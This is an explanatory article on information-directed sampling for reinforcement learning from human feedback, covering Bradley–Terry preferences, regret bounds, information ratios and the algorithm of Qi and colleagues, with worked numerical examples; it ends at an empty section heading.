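# Information-directed sampling for RLHF: what regret bounds say about exploration when language models learn from human preferences

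## What does RLHF learn from comparisons, and what does regret measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, a person picks the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of response people pick. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, and ChatGPT after it. Developers still use RLHF, now as one part of a longer training process. The human choices are expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract for them, with the data arriving in weekly batches.

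Developers who pay for each comparison want to choose the pairs well, and a body of theory addresses how to do so. One proposed method, information-directed sampling (IDS), chooses what to show people by weighing the reward expected now against the information their answers would provide. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies IDS to RLHF and states a theorem that limits how much reward such a learner loses while learning.

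### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for RLHF with InstructGPT, which was trained in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the team trained GPT-3, which had only been trained to continue text, to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them written by hired labellers. In the second, labellers ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. A reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score for the response. In the third stage, policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses to another 31,000 prompts scored higher. This stage uses the reward model's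 scores instead of human labels. Developers usually add KL regularisation, a penalty for moving the model's output distribution away from that of its starting model.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same human comparisons.

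### Collecting comparisons before training or during it

In offline RLHF, the developer collects all the comparisons of a fixed model's responses before training on them. Most implementations work this way, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025). In online RLHF, people compare new responses from the model as it improves, and the developer trains it further on their preferences.

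How often the model is updated varies widely. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes developers who gave paid raters a new model about once a week. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated their model after every 64 choices by a simulated rater, and compared this with retraining from scratch after every 400 such batches. Theory tends to assume an update after every comparison. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that it works in large batches instead because updating a large model is costly.

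Only the online case raises a question of exploration. Offline, the developer fixes all the pairs in advance, so the data may miss the responses that matter, and people's preferences can't change which pair they see next. Online, the preferences collected this week shape the model that writes next week's responses. Suppose a model produces a clearly better kind of response once in a thousand tries. If both responses in each pair come straight from the model, the better kind appears in about one comparison in 500, and training on the other 499 may make it even rarer. Exploring means deliberately showing people unusual responses, many of which will turn out to be poor.

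In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found that online collection supplied many more high-quality responses, which should help a reward model learn finer distinctions among good answers. They also worried that RLHF narrows the range of what a model writes, and so reduces the variety of the data it can collect. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still lists exploration as a central challenge of online RLHF.

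### From a choice to a reward

A choice between two responses is one bit of data, and the learner wants a reward, a number. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 0.405 gives 60%, since e^0.405 ≈ 1.5 and 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A difference of 5 gives 99.3%, so the rater's answer is almost certain and adds little information for anyone who already knew the difference.

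Developers train the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). If the predicted rewards differ by 0.405, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.51 when the rater picks the response with the higher predicted reward and 0.92 when the rater picks the other.

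The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality. The exact shape of σ is also an assumption, and it affects what can be learned. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that when the curve is unknown, comparisons may fail to determine the best policy, even if only two candidate curves are possible. A learner that knows only the order of three responses can't tell whether the middle one is better than an even gamble between the best and the worst. It also needs the sizes of the gaps between them, which it infers from comparisons using the curve. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right.

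### Two ways to describe a language model

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts step by step. The state is the situation at a given step, and an action is what the learner does in it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one full run of states and actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the policy determines when to do each. The transition is how the room then warms or cools, which the thermostat has to learn by trial.

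Qi and colleagues work in this general setting. In each round, the learner runs two policies, which produce two trajectories of H steps each, and a person says which is better. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, each with a mean between 0 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the two sums. The learner initially knows neither the rewards nor the transitions.

A language model fits the scheme in two ways. In the first, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and H is the length of the response. The transitions are known because each new token is added to the end of the text. In the second, the whole response is a single action, so H = 1 and there is no later state. The theoretical literature calls this a contextual dueling bandit. "Bandit" refers to the slot machine, where one pull brings one payoff,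 "dueling" means that the learner sees only which of two responses won, and "contextual" means that the prompt changes each time. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) adopt the second version for simplicity in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, and it matches common practice, in which the reward model scores complete responses.

Setting H = 1 makes the formulas look much better, but it only moves the size of the problem from the number of states to the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the one-step version treats each as a separate action. The token-level version has only 50,000 actions, but its states are all the partial texts, which are about as numerous as the responses. Transitions become unknown again when the model converses with a user or calls outside tools, because nobody can say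 in advance what the user or the tool will return.

### Regret

Write V(π) for the expected reward of policy π, π⋆ for the best policy, and πₜ for the policy in use in round t. Regret is the total shortfall over T rounds:

Regret(T) = [V(π⋆) − V(π₁)] + [V(π⋆) − V(π₂)] + … + [V(π⋆) − V(π_T)].

Regret depends on the environment, which the learner does not know, so theorists summarize it in one of two ways. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments under consideration, so a bound on it holds in every one of them. Bayesian regret is the average over a prior, a probability distribution that represents how plausible each environment was at the outset. Suppose an algorithm has regret of 10 in environments with a total prior probability of 99%, and 1,000 in the remaining 1%. Its worst-case regret is 1,000, but its Bayesian regret is about 20. The theorem of Qi and colleagues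 bounds Bayesian regret, so it guarantees little about an environment to which the prior gave almost no weight.

Most good bounds grow like the square root of T. Take a bound of 2√T, with H = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1:

| Rounds T | Total regret at most | Average loss per round at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

Total regret keeps rising while average regret shrinks towards zero, so the learner's typical policy approaches the best one. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 0.2 means that people prefer the better response 55% of the time, and a gap of 0.02 means 50.5%, which few developers would notice. But dividing the average regret by ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. If total regret grows in proportion to T, the learner has failed, because its average regret never falls.

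The factor multiplying √T can matter more than the √T growth itself. For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees numerical rewards, Chi and colleagues give a worst-case lower bound on regret of order √(SAH³T), with S states and A actions, or HT if that is smaller. HT is the regret of a learner that earns nothing in any round when the best policy earns the maximum, so an upper bound above HT is uninformative. An upper bound of order √(SAH³T) drops below HT only once T exceeds roughly S × A × H. With 10⁴⁷⁰ actions, no feasible number of comparisons is enough unless the analysis uses some structure in the problem.

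Low regret is also different from a good final policy. If you pick one of the T rounds at random and keep its policy, the expected shortfall equals the average regret, so low regret is enough to get a good policy, but it isn't necessary. A developer could spend 1,000 rounds showing people random responses at a loss of 0.5 each, accumulate a regret of 500, and still finish with an excellent model. Whether that regret matters depends on who read the bad responses. Paid raters lose nothing, but users who supply comparisons while trying to get their work done are harmed, and regret is a fair measure of that harm.

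The number of human labels is a separate quantity. Wang and colleagues count interactions with the environment separately from questions to people. Their procedure keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the answers so far and asks a person only about trajectories on which those functions disagree, so the number of labels needed depends on how hard the reward is to learn and not on how long the reinforcement learning runs. In the setting of Qi and colleagues, every round uses one comparison, so T counts both rounds and comparisons. The definition of regret also varies between papers. Li and Yan, for example, subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing the shortfall. A developer would probably want to know how often a rater prefers the trained model's response to a fixed baseline's, and Asghari and colleagues plot this rate against the number of choices collected.

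### Measuring what an answer teaches

IDS uses information theory to measure how much the learner gains from an answer. A coin can illustrate the three quantities involved.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

entropy(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), summing over the possible outcomes x.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.971 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0 bits.

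The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The KL divergence from p to q is the average extra surprise of someone who expects q when the truth is p. If someone believes a coin is fair but it lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.029 bits per flip. The order of p and q matters. The divergence is 1 bit per flip for someone who expects a fair coin and gets a two-headed one, but it is infinite for someone who is certain of heads and gets a fair coin, because the first tails is infinitely surprising.

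Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = entropy(Y) − average entropy of Y once X is known.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 60% bias towards heads or a 60% bias towards tails. Let X be the coin's bias and Y the result of one flip. Before the flip, heads and tails are equally likely, so Y has 1 bit of entropy. If the learner knew the bias, Y would have 0.971 bits. The flip therefore yields 0.029 bits of information about X. Seeing heads raises the learner's confidence that the coin favours heads from 50% to 60%, and the KL divergence from the old belief to the new one is also 0.029 bits.

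The same calculation applies to a human comparison, with heads meaning that the rater picks the first response. Suppose the two rewards differ by 0.405 in an unknown direction. One label then gives 0.029 of the 1 bit needed to know which response is better, so certainty would take at least 35 labels, and no finite number makes it complete. If the gap is 5 and its direction is unknown, one label gives 0.94 bits. If the learner already knows the direction and is unsure only about the size of a gap near 5, one label gives at most roughly 0.06 bits, the entropy of the rater's choice.

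## How does information-directed sampling decide what to try?

The pair of responses that would teach a learner most is often not the pair a person would most like to read. In principle, a learner could find the best trade-off by calculating its choices and rewards after every possible sequence of future answers, but there are too many sequences to do this for all but the smallest problems. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule under which the learner plans only one round ahead but still values what it will learn in that round.

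### The information ratio

For each action a, let Δ(a) be the regret the learner expects from taking it in this round. Let g(a) be the mutual information between the learning target and whatever the learner will observe after taking a. The learning target is what the learner is trying to find out, which for Russo and Van Roy is the identity of the best action. IDS chooses π(a), the probability of taking each action, to minimise the information ratio:

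Γ(π) = [Σ π(a) Δ(a)]² / Σ π(a) g(a), summing over the actions a.

The ratio is the squared regret per bit of information. Because regret is squared, an action with twice the regret of another has a lower ratio only if it provides more than four times the information. If the learner already knows which action is best, IDS takes that action.

Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025) replace the square with an adjustable exponent in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*. At one extreme the rule ignores information and becomes greedy, and towards the other it gives information more and more weight. An exponent of 2 is the setting that leads to regret bounds that grow like √T.

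### An action that is never best but worth taking

Russo and Van Roy illustrate the rule with an example. In a simplified version, a learner can write in eight styles. One style earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0, and each style is equally likely to be the one that earns 1. A ninth action also earns 0 but reveals which style earns 1, much as a clarifying question might.

Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. The ninth action isn't best in any environment, so Thompson sampling never takes it and instead tries the styles one by one. The winner is equally likely to come up in any of the eight positions, so the average number of failures is (0 + 1 + … + 7)/8 = 3.5. An optimistic algorithm does no better, because even the highest plausible estimate of the ninth action's reward is 0. A learner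 that starts with the ninth action fails only in that round.

IDS compares the two options in the first round like this:

| First action | Expected regret | Expected information | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try one style | 7/8 | 0.544 bits | 1.41 |
| Reveal the winner | 1 | 3 bits | 0.33 |

Finding one winner among eight equally likely styles takes 3 bits of information. Trying one style succeeds with probability 1/8 and then yields all 3 bits. Otherwise it rules out that style, which yields only 0.193 bits, so a trial yields 0.544 bits on average. An action that reveals the winner has slightly higher regret than a trial but yields more than five times as much information, so IDS chooses it with probability 1.

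The advantage grows with the number of styles. With 1,000 of them, Thompson sampling fails 499.5 times on average, while the revealing action still takes one round. IDS also skips the revealing action when there are too few styles for it to help. With two styles, it tries one, which leads to half a failure on average. With three, it also tries them directly, although the expected number of failures is one either way. With four or more, it reveals the winner, which is the right decision if enough rounds remain.

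IDS doesn't account for how many rounds remain, because that number isn't in the ratio. In the last round before a deadline, it would still reveal the winner, even though the knowledge would be useless and a guess would earn 1/8 on average. Russo and Van Roy designed the rule for long horizons and left a version that explores less near the end to future work.

### Why the rule is random

Suppose a familiar style pleases users half the time, and a new style pleases them either 75% or 25% of the time. The learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the new style's rate is 75%. The expected regret is 0.025 for the familiar style and 0.225 for the new one. Using the familiar style yields no information, while using the new style once yields 0.070 bits.

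A learner that always makes the same choice when it holds the same beliefs can get stuck here. If it picks the familiar style once, it learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it picks the familiar style forever. With a 10% chance of losing 0.25 every round, its expected regret grows without limit. Russo and Van Roy show that every deterministic rule of this kind has regret proportional to T for some starting beliefs.

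IDS avoids the trap by randomising. If q is the probability of using the new style, the information ratio is (0.025 + 0.2q)² / 0.070q, which is lowest at q = 0.125. IDS therefore tries the new style in one round out of eight, which doubles its expected regret from 0.025 to 0.05. Once the learner's confidence in the new style reaches one in three, IDS uses it every time. Hirling and colleagues studied the same kind of problem, a choice between a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, and found that the regret of IDS grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Classical lower bounds show that no reliable rule can have slower long-run growth.

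Some mixture of at most two actions always achieves the lowest ratio, so an algorithm can compute the probabilities by going through every pair, finding the best q for each, and keeping the best pair. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) uses the same search. A thousand actions make 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but there are far too many possible 100-token responses to search every pair. A language model would first have to supply a short list of candidates.

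### From the ratio to a regret bound

A low information ratio limits total regret for any learner, whether or not it uses IDS. In round t, Δₜ is the expected regret, gₜ is the information gain and Γₜ is the information ratio. The argument takes four steps.

1. By the definition of the ratio, Δₜ = √(Γₜ gₜ). If the learner knows only an upper limit on the ratio, regret is at most this square root.
2. Total regret is the sum over rounds, √(Γ₁g₁) + √(Γ₂g₂) + … + √(Γ_T g_T).
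3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Total regret is therefore at most √(Γ₁ + … + Γ_T) × √(g₁ + … + g_T).
4. By the chain rule for mutual information, the expected gains g₁ + … + g_T add up to the information that the whole history provides about the target. This can't exceed the target's entropy, because nobody can learn more about something than there is to know.

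If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the result is

Bayesian regret(T) ≤ √(Γ × entropy of the target × T).

The learner has a limited amount to learn about its target, and every round with substantial regret must provide some of that information. With a target of 3 bits and a ratio of at most 1.41, a round with expected regret of 0.1 must yield at least 0.1²/1.41 ≈ 0.007 bits. The learner can have about 420 such rounds before it has learned all 3 bits. At a regret of 0.05 it can have four times as many, and this trade-off produces the √T in the regret bound.

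In the example with eight styles, IDS has a ratio of 1/3 and gains 3 bits in the first round, and has no regret afterwards. Step 3 gives √(1/3) × √3 = 1, which is exactly its total regret. The final formula is much looser because it uses 1/3 as the limit on the ratio in every round, which gives √T, or about 32 after 1,000 rounds. Bounds of this kind guarantee that regret won't exceed a certain level, but the actual regret can be far lower.

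The largest possible ratio depends on how much one action reveals about the others. Russo and Van Roy proved upper bounds on it for several cases, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and measuring information in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The table applies three of these bounds to a problem with 10,000 actions over 10,000 rounds, where the entropy of the best action is at most ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats.

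| What one action reveals | Ratio at most | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome of every action | 1/2 | 215 |
| A reward that is linear in 20 known features | 10 | 960 |
| Possibly nothing about other actions | 5,000 | 21,500 |

The last bound is useless, since the total loss over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000. The second bound allows an average loss of about 0.1 per round, even though each action is tried only once on average. A useful bound for a language model also needs this kind of shared structure.

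These limits don't show that IDS beats Thompson sampling, because both methods get the same guarantee. Russo and Van Roy bounded the ratio for Thompson sampling and observed that IDS, which minimises the ratio, can't have a higher one. The evidence that IDS does better comes from examples like the revealing action and from simulations. In one simulation with ten unrelated actions and 1,000 rounds, average regret was 18.0 for IDS, 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 22.8 for Bayes UCB, the best of the optimistic rules. None of the ten actions was a revealing one, so IDS may also have an advantage in ordinary problems, though a much smaller one.

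### The learner must keep what it learns

In step 4, the gains add up to no more than the entropy only if the learner records what it learns in each round. Suppose a learner in the eight-style problem reveals the winner, forgets it, and reveals it again in the next round. Each round provides 3 bits at a regret of 1, so the ratio is always 1/3 and the formula gives a regret of at most 10 after 100 rounds. The actual regret is 100. The bound fails because the learner gains the same 3 bits every round, for a total of 300 bits about a target with only 3 bits of entropy.

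Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, repair the argument by measuring information as the fall in the learner's uncertainty about the target, given only what it has stored. The forgetful learner then gains no information, so its ratio is infinite and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Their theorem also assumes that this uncertainty never rises from one step to the next.

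An exact Bayesian learner satisfies this automatically, because its posterior contains everything the data imply about the target. A neural network may not, because training on new comparisons can partly overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, and its estimate of its own uncertainty is only approximate. For a language model, step 4 is therefore an assumption about the training procedure.

Lu and colleagues also account for actions that yield no information immediately but let the learner gain some several steps later, such as walking to a room to read a sign there. They credit each action with the information gained over the next τ steps, divided by τ, and the regret bound keeps the same form.

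### Choosing what to learn about

A learner can also seek information it doesn't need. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer always takes the product they like best from the selection, and gets a value of 1 if it is their favourite of all the products, 1/2 if it is their second favourite, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. The shop doesn't know the customer's ranking, but showing every product is optimal whatever the ranking is.

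Now suppose the shop has 17 products and gets a bonus of 0.2 for each bit it learns about the whole ranking. In the first round it shows everything and sees which product the customer likes most. In the second, showing everything again would earn 1 and teach it nothing. Hiding the favourite earns only 1/2 but reveals the second choice among the other 16 products. That is 4 bits, which adds a bonus of 0.8 and brings the total to 1.3, so the shop hides the favourite. It hides the best products for two more rounds as well, and loses about 1.9 in total earnings to get information it has no use for.

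If the target is instead the best action, its entropy is zero from the start and IDS incurs no regret. The choice of learning target therefore determines both what the learner investigates and which entropy goes into the bound. The whole environment is the simplest target to define but requires the most learning. A surrogate environment, which is a coarser version of the whole environment, is a compromise.

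### Adding information instead of dividing by it

The ratio is awkward when an action has later consequences. A policy has to specify what to do in every state, and the search for the best mixture now runs over pairs of policies, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states and the length of a trajectory. Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing the policy that maximises a sum:

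expected value of the policy + λ × information it is expected to provide about the environment.

The weight λ sets how much reward one unit of information is worth. In the eight-style problem, revealing the winner is better than trying a style whenever λ exceeds about 0.05 per bit.

A sum is easier to handle because both of its parts split up by step. The reward does so by definition, and the information does too if the learner's initial beliefs about different steps are independent. For each state and action, the learner measures the KL divergence of each possible environment's predictions from the average prediction, then averages these divergences. It multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the step's reward as a bonus, which is large where the environments that the learner still considers possible disagree. Any standard method for planning in a known environment can then find the best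 policy for the average environment with the bonuses included.

One line of algebra connects the sum to the ratio. A square is never negative, so

(Δ / (2√(λg)) − √(λg))² ≥ 0, and therefore Δ − λg ≤ Δ² / (4λg) = Γ / (4λ).

Maximising the sum is the same as minimising Δ − λg. The policy chosen this way must do at least as well on that measure as the policy with the lowest ratio, so it too satisfies Δ − λg ≤ Γ/(4λ). Adding up over T rounds gives

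Bayesian regret(T) ≤ TΓ / (4λ) + λ × total information.

A λ that is too small makes the learner explore too little, which makes the first term large, while a λ that is too large makes it give up too much reward for information, which makes the second term large. The best value is λ = ½√(TΓ / total information), which gives a bound of √(Γ × total information × T), the same as the ratio gives.

Hao and Lattimore use a slightly looser inequality and a weight twice as large. Their theorem states a bound of √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 times this quantity, but the last step of the proof in their appendix gives 1.5 times. The stated bound still holds, because the calculation above proves the bound with no extra factor.

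The more convenient method requires someone to choose λ, whereas minimizing the ratio does not. The best λ depends on the number of rounds, the ratio and the total information, and the learner is unlikely to know any of these exactly. Hao and Lattimore suggest using upper bounds on the ratio and the information. For 100 states, trajectories of 10 steps and 10,000 rounds, their formula sets λ at about 25 units of reward per nat, although an entire trajectory can earn at most 10 units. A developer would probably tune λ by experiment.

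Their final bound for the ratio form, with the whole environment as the target, is of order √(S³A²H⁴T), ignoring logarithmic factors. This exceeds the lower bound of √(SAH³T) by a factor of S√(AH). They also assume that the learner knows the rewards and has to discover the transitions, whereas when a language model writes text, the transitions are known and the rewards have to be learned.

### When asking a person has a price

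So far, the learner has received an observation automatically after every action. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study what they call a bandit alignment problem, where the learner must decide whether to consult a person at all.

The learner has N options, each of which produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. A person has an unknown preference θ between 0 and 1 for each option. Outcome 1 is worth θ and outcome 0 is worth 1 − θ, so the expected reward is φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ). If an option nearly always produces outcome 1 and the person strongly likes outcome 1, the expected reward is close to 1. The learner sees outcomes but never rewards. It can ask the person about one option, and the person says yes with probability θ. Each question uses a round and gives a reward of −1.

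No option has an expected reward below 0, so asking is never the best action, and Thompson sampling never asks. It learns a lot about which outcomes each option produces but nothing about which ones the person wants. As long as θ is equally likely to be high or low, every option has an expected reward of 1/2, and regret grows in proportion to T. Jeon and Van Roy state that Thompson sampling then picks uniformly at random. This isn't quite right with more than two options, because an option with a predictable outcome is more likely to turn out best. Regret still grows in proportion to T, since all the options have the same expected reward.

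Asking on a fixed schedule also fails. A learner that asks at least once every 100 rounds loses at least 1/100 per round on average, no matter how long it runs, so a good learner has to ask less and less often.

Jeon and Van Roy also consider learners that explore for a fixed number of rounds and then act on their best estimate. They think current practice follows this pattern, with developers collecting preferences before a model's release and the model only using them afterwards. However long the exploration phase is, it may end with the learner favoring the wrong option. The learner then loses a constant amount in every later round, so regret is again proportional to T.

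This result depends on fixing the length of the exploration phase while T grows. A developer who knows T can lengthen the phase for longer deployments. If the phase lasts a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), a standard calculation gives regret of about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, because the regret from exploring and the regret from the remaining errors then grow at the same rate.

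For IDS, Jeon and Van Roy prove the bound

regret(T) ≤ √(33 ln 4T) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4),

where |A| counts the options and the questions together. It grows more slowly than T and more slowly than |A|, so average regret falls towards zero, which neither Thompson sampling nor exploration of fixed length achieves. But T^(3/4) is worse than the T^(2/3) available to a developer who plans the exploration phase around T. IDS has the advantage of not needing to know T. The constants are also large. With 16 options and 16 questions, the bound drops below 2T, the most that any learner could lose, only after about a billion rounds.

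In simulations, IDS did far better than its bound. Jeon and Van Roy ran it on 10 random problems with 16 options each, and its regret grew as about 16√t. At 100,000 rounds that is about 5,000, while the theorem's bound is 1.6 million. The learners with a fixed exploration phase spent 3,200 or 16,000 rounds on it, enough to try every action 100 or 500 times, and in some problems still settled on the wrong option. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the regret of IDS actually grows as √(|A|T), as it does in ordinary bandit problems. Ten small problems are weak evidence for that, but the gap between 5,000 and 1.6 million suggests that the bound is far above the regret IDS actually incurs.

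The learner that Qi and colleagues analyse has less to decide, because it chooses which two trajectories to ask a person about but not whether to ask.

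## How is the method applied to human comparisons?

In each round, a person compares two trajectories. The learner chooses the policy that produces one of them, and the other comes from a baseline policy that the developer picks at the start and never changes. In Algorithm 1, which Qi and colleagues propose, the learner therefore searches for a single policy that balances expected reward against information, rather than a pair of policies. For a language model, a natural baseline would be the model after supervised fine-tuning.

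The developer also supplies a prior over possible transitions, a prior over possible reward functions, and λ, the weight on information. Each round has five steps.

1. The learner updates its beliefs about transitions from the states it has seen.
2. It updates its beliefs about rewards from the choices people have made.
3. It picks the policy with the highest sum of expected reward and weighted information.
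4. It runs this policy and the baseline once each, which gives two trajectories.
5. A person picks the better trajectory, and the learner adds both trajectories and the choice to its history.

Qi and colleagues assume that every trajectory starts from the same state. For a language model, that would mean using the same prompt in every round, so a developer would have to extend the algorithm to draw a new prompt each time and give it to both policies.

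### The two updates

Both updates follow Bayes' rule. The learner multiplies its prior belief in each possibility by the probability which that possibility gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a candidate set of transition probabilities P, the belief at the start of round t is

ρₜ(P) ∝ ρ(P) × ∏ P(next state | state, action),

where ρ(P) is the prior and the product covers every step of the trajectories that the learner's own policy has produced so far. Suppose a chatbot asks clarifying questions, and the learner thinks it equally likely that 80% or 50% of users will answer one. If three of the first four users answer, the first candidate gave this sequence a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 and the second gave it 0.5⁴ = 0.063. The learner's confidence in the 80% figure rises from 50% to 62%. When the model is only writing text, it knows the transitions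 already and can skip this update.

The formula leaves out the baseline's trajectories, although they pass through the same environment and are equally good evidence about it. This is probably an oversight, since Qi and colleagues include both trajectories in the learner's history. A developer could add the missing terms.

For a candidate reward function r, the belief is

ρₜ(r) ∝ ρ(r) × ∏ σ(r(chosen trajectory) − r(rejected trajectory)),

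with one factor for each past comparison. Each factor is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person actually made.

As an example of such an update, suppose responses have four steps, so their rewards lie between 0 and 4. The learner's policy writes an answer with worked examples, and the baseline writes a plain one. The learner assigns a 30% probability to a reward function in which people like examples and 70% to one in which they find them tedious. The rater then picks the answer with examples.

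| Candidate reward function | Reward with examples | Reward of plain answer | Probability of this choice | Prior | Prior × probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like examples | 3.5 | 1.5 | σ(2) = 0.881 | 0.3 | 0.264 | 50% |
| People find them tedious | 1.0 | 1.5 | σ(−0.5) = 0.378 | 0.7 | 0.264 | 50% |

A second comparison with the same result would raise the first candidate to 70%. If the rater had picked the plain answer in the first comparison, the first candidate would have fallen from 30% to 8%.

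With two candidates, this takes a few multiplications. A reward model has billions of adjustable parameters, and each setting of them is a separate candidate, so no computer can go through them all. *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* points to approximations for neural networks, such as training several networks and using their disagreement as a measure of the learner's uncertainty. Qi and colleagues assume exact updates.

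### Choosing the policy

In step 3, the learner picks the policy π that maximises

Eₜ[V(π)] + (λ/2) × Iₜ(learning target; trajectories, choice and step rewards).

The first term is the expected reward of π under the learner's current beliefs. The second term is the mutual information between the learning target and everything in the second half of the bracket if the learner runs π this round. When there are many states, Qi and colleagues use a surrogate environment as the target. The objective is the additive rule from *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, with λ/2 in place of λ.

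The learner that is now undecided about worked examples expects a reward of (3.5 + 1.0)/2 = 2.25 from an answer that includes them. It could instead write an answer in bullet points, whose reward it knows to be 2.5. Bullet points are the better choice for this round, by 0.25, but the learner would gain no information from using them. An answer with examples would give it up to 0.69 nats (1 bit) of information about people's taste if it saw the rewards with little noise. The learner writes the answer with examples if λ/2 × 0.69 exceeds 0.25, so λ must be above about 0.72.

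The learner will thus give up λ/2 units of reward for one nat. The theorem of Qi and colleagues sets λ at

λ = √(α² T H / log K).

Here α, which is at most H + 1, measures how widely rewards and values can vary, and K is a covering number whose logarithm measures how much there is to learn. This λ best balances the two terms in the regret bound for the additive rule, with α²H as the limit on the information ratio and log K as the limit on total information. It grows with the square root of T, so making a run four times as long doubles the weight the rule gives to information.

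If λ didn't grow with T, the learner could get stuck with a familiar style. In the earlier example, the learner also has a new style with a 10% chance of being better. Trying it lowers expected reward by 0.2 and provides 0.049 nats of information, so the additive rule tries it only if λ is above about 8. With a smaller λ, the learner keeps the familiar style forever, because maximising the sum, unlike minimising the ratio, never requires it to randomise. The theorem's formula gives λ ≈ 1.2√T here, which exceeds 8 once the run is about 50 rounds long, so the learner never tries the new style in a shorter run.

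At 10,000 rounds, the same formula gives a λ of 120. The learner would then give up 60 units of reward for one nat of information, although a single response can earn at most 1 unit. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments or simulations, so it is hard to say whether a developer should use a value near this.

### Information that nobody receives

A person compares two trajectories and returns one bit, so the learner never sees the reward at each step. The objective's information term still includes those rewards as if the learner saw them, so it measures the information that a learner who could see them would gain.

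In the example, the rater's choice between an answer with worked examples and the baseline's answer would yield only 0.145 nats, about a fifth of the 0.69 nats that the objective counts. If the objective counted only the information the learner will receive, λ would have to exceed 3.4, not 0.72, before the learner gave up the bullet points.

A developer can't correct the overestimate just by lowering λ, because it varies between policies. In some cases, the learner seeks information that comparisons can't provide. Suppose a response has two steps that always occur together, and the learner knows that they earn 1 in total but not which of them earns it. Seeing the step rewards would settle the question, but the comparison depends only on the total, so the learner's beliefs stay at 50–50 however many comparisons it collects. It therefore gives this response the same bonus, about 0.35λ, in every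 round. If another response earns a known 1.2, any λ above about 0.6 makes the learner choose the worse response forever. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the learner's beliefs converge on the true environment.

Counting the hidden rewards makes the calculation easier, because the learner can turn the information into a bonus for each step. A person's choice can't be split by step, because it depends on both complete trajectories. In Approximate-IDS, a faster variant of the algorithm, Qi and colleagues drop the choice from the information term. The learner still uses people's choices to update its beliefs, but what it expects to learn from them no longer affects which policy it picks.

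### An opponent that never improves

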